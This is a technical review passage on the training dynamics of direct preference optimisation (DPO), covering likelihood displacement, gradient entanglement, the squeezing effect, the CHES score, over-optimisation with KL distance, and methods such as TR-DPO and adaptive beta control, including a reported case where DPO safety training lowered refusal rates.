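Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When the models were trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", much of the probability went to other spellings of "Yes", which is benign. When the two answers had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning often gained probability. The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability is therefore a poor guide to the harm. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell by 0.96, but the tokens that replaced it still meant yes. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell by only 0.21, but some of it went to "yes".

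Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, long responses or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Displacement still occurred in these runs, which used one training example, one-token responses and models of up to eight billion parameters. It also occurred when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning or replaced DPO with IPO.

The theory treats each hidden embedding as if training could adjust it directly, ignoring how the network computes it. Under that assumption, the downward push on the preferred token's log-probability is stronger when its unembedding is more closely aligned with the rejected token's, and when other likely tokens' unembeddings are aligned with $W_w - W_l$, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This difference often had a large component unrelated to the preferred token's own unembedding.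 Since directions in this space tend to encode meaning, that component could explain why tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings gain probability.

### Two forces on the preferred response

The same reasoning extends to responses of any length. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ again be the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities with respect to all the model's parameters. A preference loss moves the parameters in the direction $d_w g_w - d_l g_l$, where the weights $d_w$ and $d_l$ depend on the loss. A small step changes any quantity by the inner product of that quantity's gradient with the step. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics Beyond Likelihood Displacement*, therefore write the rates of change over training time $t$ as

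$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) = d_w \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - d_l \langle g_w, g_l \rangle,$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) = d_w \langle g_w, g_l \rangle - d_l \lVert g_l \rVert^2.$$

In the first equation, $d_w \lVert g_w \rVert^2$ is the contribution of the preferred response's own gradient, which raises its probability. The other term comes from the rejected response. It lowers the preferred response's probability if the two gradients point in similar directions, because the parameter changes that make the rejected response less likely then do the same to the preferred one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues derived this relationship earlier for DPO and many of its variants in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024), and named it gradient entanglement.

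In DPO, both weights equal $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. This common factor affects how fast the log-probabilities move but not whether they rise or fall, so the shrinking weight described earlier can slow likelihood displacement but can't reverse it. IPO's two weights are also equal, so its finite target can stop the movement but doesn't change its direction before then. With equal weights, the margin grows in proportion to $\lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the loss can improve in all three cases below. The table assumes weights of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 between the gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

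| Length of $g_w$ | Length of $g_l$ | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | +2.8 | +0.2 | +2.6 |

The preferred response loses probability when the rejected response's gradient is large enough, and Yuan and colleagues often found the rejected response's gradient to be larger than the preferred response's. One possible reason is that, under the softmax function, less likely tokens tend to have larger gradients. With only two tokens, the gradient with respect to the logits has length 0.14 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.40 for a token with probability 0.01. As DPO makes the rejected response less likely, its gradient may therefore grow and push the preferred response's probability down more strongly. The reverse case, in which both responses become more likely, matters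 most in safety training, where the main purpose may be to stop the model producing the rejected response.

### The disentanglement band

Chen and colleagues used the two equations to work out which weights avoid both problems. Let $\rho$ be the cosine similarity of the gradients, and suppose it is positive, as it usually is in fine-tuning. The preferred response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise if

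$$\rho\, \frac{\lVert g_l \rVert}{\lVert g_w \rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\, \frac{\lVert g_l \rVert}{\lVert g_w \rVert}.$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability when the ratio is below the band, and both gain when it is above. In the second row of the table the band runs from 1.2 to 3.3, so DPO's ratio of 1 is slightly too low. In the third row it runs from 0.3 to 0.83, and the same ratio is too high. The two bands don't overlap, so no fixed ratio suits every pair.

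The band also narrows as the gradients become more alike. Its upper limit is $1/\rho^2$ times its lower limit, which is a factor of 2.8 when $\rho = 0.6$ but only 1.1 when $\rho = 0.95$. If the gradients are perpendicular or point in opposing directions, any positive weights work.

Chen and colleagues tracked the band while training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that DPO and IPO often lowered the probability of both responses. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), a variant that does more to raise the preferred response's probability, tended to exceed the band's upper limit, and both probabilities rose. Chen and colleagues' remedy, reward calibration, continually adjusts the two weights towards the middle of the band.

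The band applies to one pair at one moment, and the sign of the change can reverse during a run, as it did for "No" in the toy model. Chen and colleagues say they use the equations to find the conditions for a rise or fall, not to predict a run's exact path.

Training on other pairs in the dataset also affects the preferred response's probability. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues showed that another pair's influence depends on how similar the two prompts' hidden embeddings are. If two similar prompts have opposite labels, training on each one lowers the probability of the other's preferred token. Even when the labels don't conflict, a pair that promotes a token already likely for another prompt can shift probability to that token from the other prompt's preferred one.

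### Words that both responses share

The log-probability of a longer response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it. For example, the preferred response might be "Positive sentiment" and the rejected response "Negative sentiment". The first words are alternatives in the same context, as in the one-token case. But "sentiment" appears in both responses, and the DPO gradient pushes its probability up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". The two contexts are similar, so the model uses many of the same parameters for both.

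The two pushes on the shared word can differ in size. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability, so a token that is already likely gets a small push. Suppose "sentiment" has probability 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative". Training pushes its logit up by 0.1 for the preferred response and down by 0.4 for the rejected one. If both pushes act on the same logit, the net change is −0.3.

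Yuan and colleagues analysed a simplified model of this kind for two responses that differ in one word. To a first approximation, training on the pair makes the differing word in the preferred response more likely, makes the shared words after it less likely, and leaves the probability of the shared words before it unchanged. A longer shared ending therefore makes the preferred response as a whole more likely to lose probability. The proof assumes that the model gives the ending a higher probability after the preferred word than after the other word, as in the example.

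They tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. DPO raised the preferred response's log-probability when the answer was just "Positive" or "Negative". The log-probability fell when both answers ended with "sentiment", and fell further when they ended with "sentiment based on my judgement". The two responses' gradients also became more similar as the shared ending grew longer. When shared words came both before and after the label, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

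In the runs with shared endings, the preferred response lost probability even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The experiment supports the claim that overlap between the responses worsens the problem, but the gradient condition did not reliably predict a fall even in this small model.

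### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, investigated which responses gain the lost probability by studying the downward push on its own. Consider a single softmax with freely adjustable logits, and take a gradient step of size $s$ that lowers the log-probability of output $l$. The step changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_l = -s\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_j = +s\,p_j \quad \text{for every other output } j,$$

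where $p_j$ is the current probability of output $j$. Every other logit rises, but in proportion to how likely that output already is. The table shows the result of one step with $s = 1$, applied either to the least likely or to the most likely of four outputs.

| Output | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
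| C | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D frees less than 0.01 of probability, but A gains 0.10, mostly from B and C, which training did not target. This is the squeezing effect. Pushing down A is much less disruptive because all the other outputs gain.

Ren and Sutherland proved that, in a classifier where only the last layer changes, the targeted output always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains. Outputs like B and C only tend to lose probability, and this tendency is stronger when the distribution is more concentrated and the targeted output is less likely. Rejected responses written by people or other models are often very unlikely under the policy, so they resemble D. Responses sampled from the policy are more like A, which Ren and Sutherland offer as one reason why on-policy data often works better.

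They then looked for the effect in language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random text. Nearly all of these became less likely during DPO. Paraphrases of the preferred response lost probability faster than the response itself, because DPO directly pushed up only the response.

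Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. This rise shows that the model's predictions became far more concentrated on its top choices, which can lead to repetitive text. The sum is not the probability of an answer that the model would write, because the preferred text supplied the context at every position.

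An experiment by Ren and Sutherland gives more direct evidence about the cause. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters on both the preferred and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. The model was slightly worse at first, winning 47% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned only on preferred responses. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. Other responses also lost probability more slowly. The result fits the squeezing account, although the extra fine-tuning also gave the model twice as many responses to learn from.

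#### Does squeezing explain displacement?

Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. In Ren and Sutherland's simplified classifier, adding DPO's upward push on a preferred output in the same context exactly cancels the $s\,p_j$ terms. This leaves only the +1 and −1 update, which can't lower the preferred output's probability. If B is preferred and D rejected, a full DPO step raises B's probability from 0.20 to 0.41, whereas the downward push alone lowers it to 0.14.

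Ren and Sutherland accept that the upward and downward pushes cancel in identical contexts, but expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts are dissimilar. This is plausible for long responses, since after the first differing word the rejected response's tokens follow text that the preferred response does not contain. Ren and Sutherland left the interaction between the two pushes to later work. The squeezing effect therefore explains well where the downward push sends probability, but explaining why the preferred response itself loses probability also requires the effects of shared parameters.

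*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the simplified setting to analyse the upward and downward pushes separately, on the grounds that several patterns seen in this setting also appear when real language models are fine-tuned.

DPO's own weight only partly protects against squeezing, because it starts at the same value for every pair, even when the rejected response is already extremely improbable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that contribute little to the loss. DPO's weight is often still too large for these responses to suppress their oversized gradient. The gate that Mouiche and Bahi added to DPO reduces this gradient directly.

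### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

Comparing full gradients for every pair would be expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure from the hidden embeddings. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

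$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

This score has the same form as the two-force equation for the preferred response, but with the sign reversed. It is the overlap between the responses minus the preferred response's own term, so a high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability. In the full derivation, each inner product of hidden embeddings has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive and set them all to 1. A developer can then score a whole dataset by running the model over it once, without any training.

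Suppose $H_w$ has norm 10 and its cosine similarity with $H_l$ is 0.8. The score is $80 - 100 = -20$ if $H_l$ also has norm 10, and $160 - 100 = 60$ if $H_l$ has norm 20. Longer responses tend to have sums with larger norms, because the hidden embeddings in current models mostly point in similar directions. Pairs with a long rejected response therefore tend to get high scores. A length-normalised version of CHES reduces this bias by using averages instead of sums.

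To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by score. They took five groups of 512 pairs, spaced from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each. The preferred responses' log-probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. This order held for every model they tried.

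Two simpler measures of similarity did not predict displacement: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and a measure that compared only the final hidden embeddings. The edit distance result is compatible with the GPT-2 experiment, where responses differing by one word caused trouble. Yuan and colleagues built those pairs to isolate the effect of shared words, while pairs in ordinary preference datasets differ in many other ways.

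### When safety training made models less safe

Displacement was most harmful in an experiment meant to make models refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues started with two chat models that already refused most such requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

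On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training a model to prefer one refusal to another resembles training it to prefer "No" to "Never", and probability shifted to compliance. Refusal rates dropped both when the researchers trained only on pairs of refusals and when they trained only on pairs of non-refusals. Choosing the winner at random when both responses were of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's choices were not the cause.

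The models generated all of these responses themselves. On-policy data may weaken the squeezing effect, but it did not prevent catastrophic displacement here, and it may have contributed to the displacement by producing so many pairs of similar responses.

Razin and colleagues compared three repairs:

- **Filtering by CHES.** They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. Refusal rates rose instead of falling.
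- **Adding a supervised term.** This term in the loss directly raises the preferred response's likelihood. It also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less than filtering did.
- **Using more varied responses.** They replaced the models' own responses with human-labelled ones from a range of other models. The preferred responses became more likely, and the drop in refusals did not occur.

Filtering worked about as well when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. It probably worked largely because of which pairs it removed. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest scores, so the filter tended to keep pairs in which one response refused and the other complied, which are the pairs whose labels teach the model to refuse.

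The case for filtering is weaker outside safety training. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models at following general instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. They leave open whether CHES filtering would help in that setting. Later evidence also shows quality improving while likelihood falls. Displacement is riskier in mathematics, because a problem has few correct answers and almost any probability they lose goes to wrong ones.

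## How quality changes as the model moves away from its reference

To tell whether likelihood displacement is benign or harmful, researchers have to sample from the policy and rate its answers, ideally at many distances from the reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) did this for DPO, IPO and SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They examined whether DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit, a question the original DPO paper had left open.

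Researchers fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, then trained them for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each model size and loss, so some runs stayed near the reference model and others moved far from it. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset, at four checkpoints during the epoch and again at the end.

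### The rise and fall of quality

With all three losses, win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint (a small $\beta$) tended to do best after about 25% of the epoch. After that, their KL divergence kept growing while their win rates declined. The policy had not yet seen any pair twice, so repeated data can't explain the decline.

Small models over-optimised sooner. At the same settings, the one-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL divergences than the larger models and began to deteriorate almost immediately. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly, but IPO, which has a finite target margin, stayed closer to the reference, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. DPO and SLiC also over-optimised in a check with a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

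Rafailov and colleagues fitted the results with a formula from earlier work on over-optimisation in RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ is quality, measured by win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well. The table gives the gain implied by each of the two good fits, as a share of the gain at the peak.

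| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain under the formula | Gain under a quadratic in $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Under both curves, a policy that stops at a quarter of the best distance keeps most of the gain, while one that goes to four times the best distance loses more. The curves give different losses for a large overshoot, so neither is reliable beyond the range that the researchers measured.

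In RLHF, the usual explanation for over-optimisation is that the policy generates unfamiliar text and the reward model scores it inaccurately. DPO does not sample from the policy during training, so Rafailov and colleagues instead attribute over-optimisation to the loss, which leaves the policy free to favour responses absent from the data. They illustrated this with a small network that chose one of three actions at each step and learned from a single preference. All three losses they tested moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, although results varied considerably between DPO runs.

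The size of $\beta$ may also affect how quality changes. DPO implicitly values an unfinished response at a soft maximum over the values of every possible next token, including tokens that no training example contains. A smaller $\beta$ brings the soft maximum closer to the true maximum, so a single overrated token has more influence.

### Length as an easy feature to exploit

Response length is the clearest example of something a policy can exploit. Annotators often favour longer answers, and DPO can amplify this tendency. Rafailov and colleagues review earlier work that found DPO responses kept getting longer after their win rate stopped improving.

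They sampled responses from each policy and tested how much response length alone could explain the variation in log-ratio. Length explained much more of the variation for the one-billion-parameter model than for the two larger models, and more in runs that stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest feature that predicts the labels.

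Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with an added length penalty, and its win rate still rose and then fell, perhaps more sharply than without the penalty. The model also did worse than ordinary DPO at small KL divergences, though it did better in comparisons that adjusted for length. The policy must therefore have been exploiting features other than length.

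### Training statistics that miss the peak

Preference accuracy and training loss, both recorded during training, are poor guides to where win rate peaks. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the implicit reward ranks the preferred response higher. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between this accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak correlation for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no more informative. Both statistics are calculated on responses supplied to the policy, whereas win rate depends on the responses it generates.

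The preferred response's probability is also hard to interpret. In the standard procedure, developers fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses, so these resemble samples from the reference model. Averaging their log-ratios then gives approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

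The average log-ratio of the preferred responses must therefore fall below zero as soon as the policy moves away from its reference. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the size of this fall and found the same hump-shaped curve. Quality improved as the preferred responses lost some probability, then declined once they had lost too much. The researchers conclude that some loss is necessary for improvement under the standard procedure.

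This argument is convincing for summaries, since a post has many good summaries and the policy can move probability among them. But the argument is about an average, so it does not identify which responses gain probability. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, responses that complied with harmful requests gained it. The approximation also weakens when the preferred responses come from a source that the reference model has not learned to imitate. A developer who sees the probability fall therefore still needs to read or score samples from the policy.

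### How much distance the data can support

More comparisons should let a policy move further before quality declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much further in a simplified model. True rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. If a policy learns from $M$ comparisons and its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$, its average gain in true reward can't exceed

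$$s\,\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The number of comparisons limits the achievable gain. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. At best, the policy chooses the best of these, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2 \log n}$. Once $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, moving further from the reference adds risk but no achievable gain.

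The maximum KL divergence that the data can support grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If one response in a hundred suits a prompt, 92,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of at most 7.5, and ten times as many support at most 9.8. This bound applies to any method that learns from the comparisons, including DPO, but only under the model's assumptions.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with reward models instead of DPO. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them to select or reweight responses from a fixed language model. With the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Because $\log M$ explained 99.0%, the exact form is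 uncertain, but the returns to extra data clearly diminish. No one has yet shown that the peak in DPO training follows the same law.

### Where the pairs come from

The effect of a given amount of training also depends on whether the model being trained generated the responses. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe three tendencies in DPO: the likelihood of rejected responses drops drastically, learning degrades into merely suppressing those responses, and probability spreads to unseen ones. They expect all three to be milder with on-policy data.

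Their argument compares how sensitive the loss is to each response's probability:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_l \mid x)} \bigg/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If the preferred response is 100 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability as to the preferred response's. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the sensitivity to the preferred response vanishes. This happens sooner when rejected responses come from another source, because they often start out improbable.

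The ratio is easy to misread because training adjusts logits, not raw probabilities. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues show that the two pushes on individual tokens' logits have the same scale, which agrees with the shared weight in the DPO gradient. They too attribute the fall in the preferred response's probability to the words that both responses share.

They then trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using four combinations of sources for the preferred and rejected responses. For the model-written pairs, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. The other sources were the dataset's own solutions for preferred responses and a weaker Qwen model's answers for rejected ones. The table shows the share of 2,000 test problems for which GPT-4 graded both the answer and the method as fully correct.

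| Preferred from | Rejected from | 13B model | 33B model | Change in preferred log-probability per token (33B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 6.0% | 25.7% | – |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 7.9% | 29.9% | −0.003 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2-33B | 4.8% | 29.2% | +0.158 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | 4.3% | 28.2% | +0.002 |
| Dataset | Qwen | 3.2% | 28.6% | +0.057 |

Every combination improved the larger model's score on the main test, and the differences between combinations are not much larger than the sampling error of about one percentage point. On a second mathematics test, however, its score fell from 79.5% to 72.2% and 74.8% with the two mixed combinations. The smaller model improved on the main test only with pairs written entirely by Baichuan2-33B, which were not strictly on-policy for it. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models write alike, but the smaller model assigned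 the preferred answers in these pairs an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, whereas Baichuan2-33B assigned them −0.36. The smaller model still assigned them a much higher probability than the dataset's solutions, which averaged −1.68.

For both models, the preferred responses lost probability only in the combination that performed best. The dataset's solutions started out improbable, and making them more probable did not bring better results. This supports the view that a small fall in the probability of preferred responses can accompany improvement.

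On-policy data did not prevent the collapse in refusals, so the quality and variety of the responses matter too. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised policy that can adjust each response separately. For such a policy, DPO makes a response more likely if it is preferred over the responses it is compared with in the data more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. DPO does not directly adjust a good answer that never appears in the data.

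Kim and colleagues tried improving the preferred responses in rounds, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. They replaced each preferred response with the best of the model's own samples, as chosen by a reward model, ran DPO, and then repeated the process with samples from the new policy. The first-round policy won 52.7% of comparisons against a policy trained with DPO on the original data, and the second-round policy won 58.6%. The second-round policy also had an extra stage of training, so better data may not account for the whole gain.

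### Beta and early stopping

The simplest control on distance is $\beta$. In the runs by Rafailov and colleagues, a smaller $\beta$ led to a larger final KL divergence, but *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows that this relation reverses when $\beta$ is very small. Suppose that training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Solving for the margin gives

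$$m = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau.$$

With $\tau = 0.0006$, roughly the value that fitted the experiments, the final margin is 51 for $\beta = 0.1$, 275 for $\beta = 0.01$ and about 460 near the peak at $\beta = 0.0028$. When $\beta$ is below 0.0012, the gradient is too weak to move the policy. Runs with a four-billion-parameter Qwen model followed this pattern. Their final KL divergence per token was 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$, and the policy barely moved at the smallest values of $\beta$. These runs used plain gradient descent. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient, which hides much of the effect, and most developers use a larger $\beta$.

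Losses are also misleading when $\beta$ differs between runs. Two runs, one with half the $\beta$ and twice the learning rate of the other, had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three. Their length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers, differed by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ makes such runs distinguishable without changing the optimum.

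Early stopping limits how far the model moves from its reference by cutting the number of training steps. The peak in quality at a quarter of an epoch suggests that loosely constrained runs need to stop well before they have used all the data. Loss and accuracy do not reveal this peak, so a developer has to save checkpoints, sample from each and compare the answers. These measures can keep improving with longer training. In a second epoch of DPO on mathematics, Yan and colleagues' model ranked 100% of its training pairs correctly, which they interpret as overfitting.

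### Moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, instead let the reference model follow the policy. Their method, TR-DPO ("trust region" DPO), has two versions. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every fixed number of steps. A soft update moves the reference's parameters a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the policy's after every step.

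Each update shrinks the margins, or resets them to zero, which restores the gradient weight. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that under ordinary DPO, once the preferred responses have begun to lose probability, the flattening loss makes the trend hard to reverse. But a larger weight strengthens both halves of the gradient equally, so it does not necessarily reverse the trend. Their evidence for the hypothesis is a toy problem like the one above, in which sequences outside the data gained probability under DPO and lost it under TR-DPO.

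The soft version differs from DPO more than it may seem. With $\alpha = 0.6$, if the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by only two thirds of a step. The margins then stay close to zero and the weight close to $\beta/2$, so the learning rate and the number of steps are almost the only limits on how far the policy moves.

On AlpacaEval 2, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model had a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% after DPO, 27.3% after TR-DPO with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figure from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied. The gain was smaller when training started from the chat version of Llama 3, which scored 40.3% after DPO, 43.5% after TR-DPO with soft updates and 42.8% with hard updates.

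TR-DPO had mixed results against DPO on Pythia models. With 2.8 billion parameters, it won more often than it lost on both dialogue and summarisation. With 6.9 billion, the version with soft updates lost on both tasks, while the version with hard updates won. With 12 billion, both versions narrowly lost on summarisation.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the methods at equal KL divergence from the original model. They used the smallest Pythia model and had GPT-4 rate qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. The methods' ratings were similar at small distances. At larger distances, DPO's ratings fell, while TR-DPO's held up and reached a higher peak. The safe distance therefore depends partly on how the model is trained, so a KL limit chosen for one method may not suit another.

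### Adjusting beta by feedback

A fixed $\beta$ can't respond if a run drifts faster than expected. DualLoop-DPO, which Chai (2026) introduced in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, changes it during training with two feedback loops:

$$\beta = \beta_{\text{base}}\,(1 + 4H), \qquad \beta_{\text{base}} \leftarrow \beta_{\text{base}}\, \exp\left(0.01 \times \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}} - 0.04}{0.04}\right).$$

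The fast loop raises $\beta$ on batches where the model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy $H$. The slow loop compares a running average of the KL divergence with a target of 0.04 and raises the base value of $\beta$ if the policy has drifted too far. It makes no change when the average is within 10% of the target, and it keeps the base value between 0.05 and 2. If the divergence stays at twice the target, the base value rises by 1% per step, so it doubles in about 70 steps.

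One loop uses $\beta$ to strengthen learning, while the slow loop uses it to restrain learning. Differentiating the gradient weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is a pair's margin, shows that raising $\beta$ reduces the weight only when $\beta m$ exceeds about 1.28. For pairs with smaller margins, the slow loop's correction initially makes the policy update larger, at least under plain gradient descent.

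Chai tested DualLoop-DPO on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with only about 300 pairs and 120 steps. Two AI judges preferred its answers to those of DPO with a fixed $\beta$ in 86% of comparisons. Removing the running average lowered the win rate to 78%, and removing the fast loop lowered it to 80%. The judges disagreed about how it compared with earlier methods that adapt $\beta$. Against β-DPO, for example, the first judge gave it a win rate of 91% and the second 64%. On Anthropic's safety prompts, DualLoop-DPO beat the other DPO versions but won only 30.5% of comparisons with the untrained base model. Keeping the KL divergence near a target evidently did not preserve the base model's safety in this small test.

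*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adjusts $\beta$ in the other direction. Its controller lowers $\beta$ as the average margin grows, so that $\beta m$ stays near a chosen target and the loss remains sensitive to further changes. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.2% for DPO and at most 20.3% for preset $\beta$ schedules. The controller does not measure KL divergence, so the policy can continue to drift while the training signal stays steady.

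## Changing the loss to protect the preferred response

Early stopping and a lower learning rate limit how far DPO moves the policy, but the loss still gives equal weight to raising the log-probability of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one. Several methods therefore change the loss or its gradient. Unlike CHES filtering, these methods keep every preference pair.

Most of these losses have the form $-\log \sigma(u)$. In DPO, $u = \beta(\rho_w - \rho_l)$, where $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. As before, $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the weights on the upward and downward pushes. The ratio $d_w/d_l$ is always 1 in DPO, and most of the repairs raise it.

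Above the disentanglement band, the rejected response gains probability too, so a higher ratio is not always better. Evidence that a repair stops the preferred response from losing probability does not show that it improves the answers.

### Extra support for the preferred response

The simplest repair adds the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

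Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 340B model (2024) was among the works that proposed this. The weights become

$$d_w = \beta\sigma(-\beta m) + \alpha, \qquad d_l = \beta\sigma(-\beta m).$$

With the common settings $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the gradient weights on the preferred and rejected responses start at 1.05 and 0.05, a ratio of 21. As the margin $m$ grows, the DPO part of each weight shrinks while $\alpha$ stays fixed, so the ratio reaches about 210 when $\beta m = 3$. *Rethinking DPO* objects that training then amounts to little more than supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, with nothing to keep the policy near its reference. The imbalance is much smaller in implementations that average the supervised loss over tokens. For a 100-token response, $\alpha = 1$ then adds only 0.01 to the preferred response's weight.

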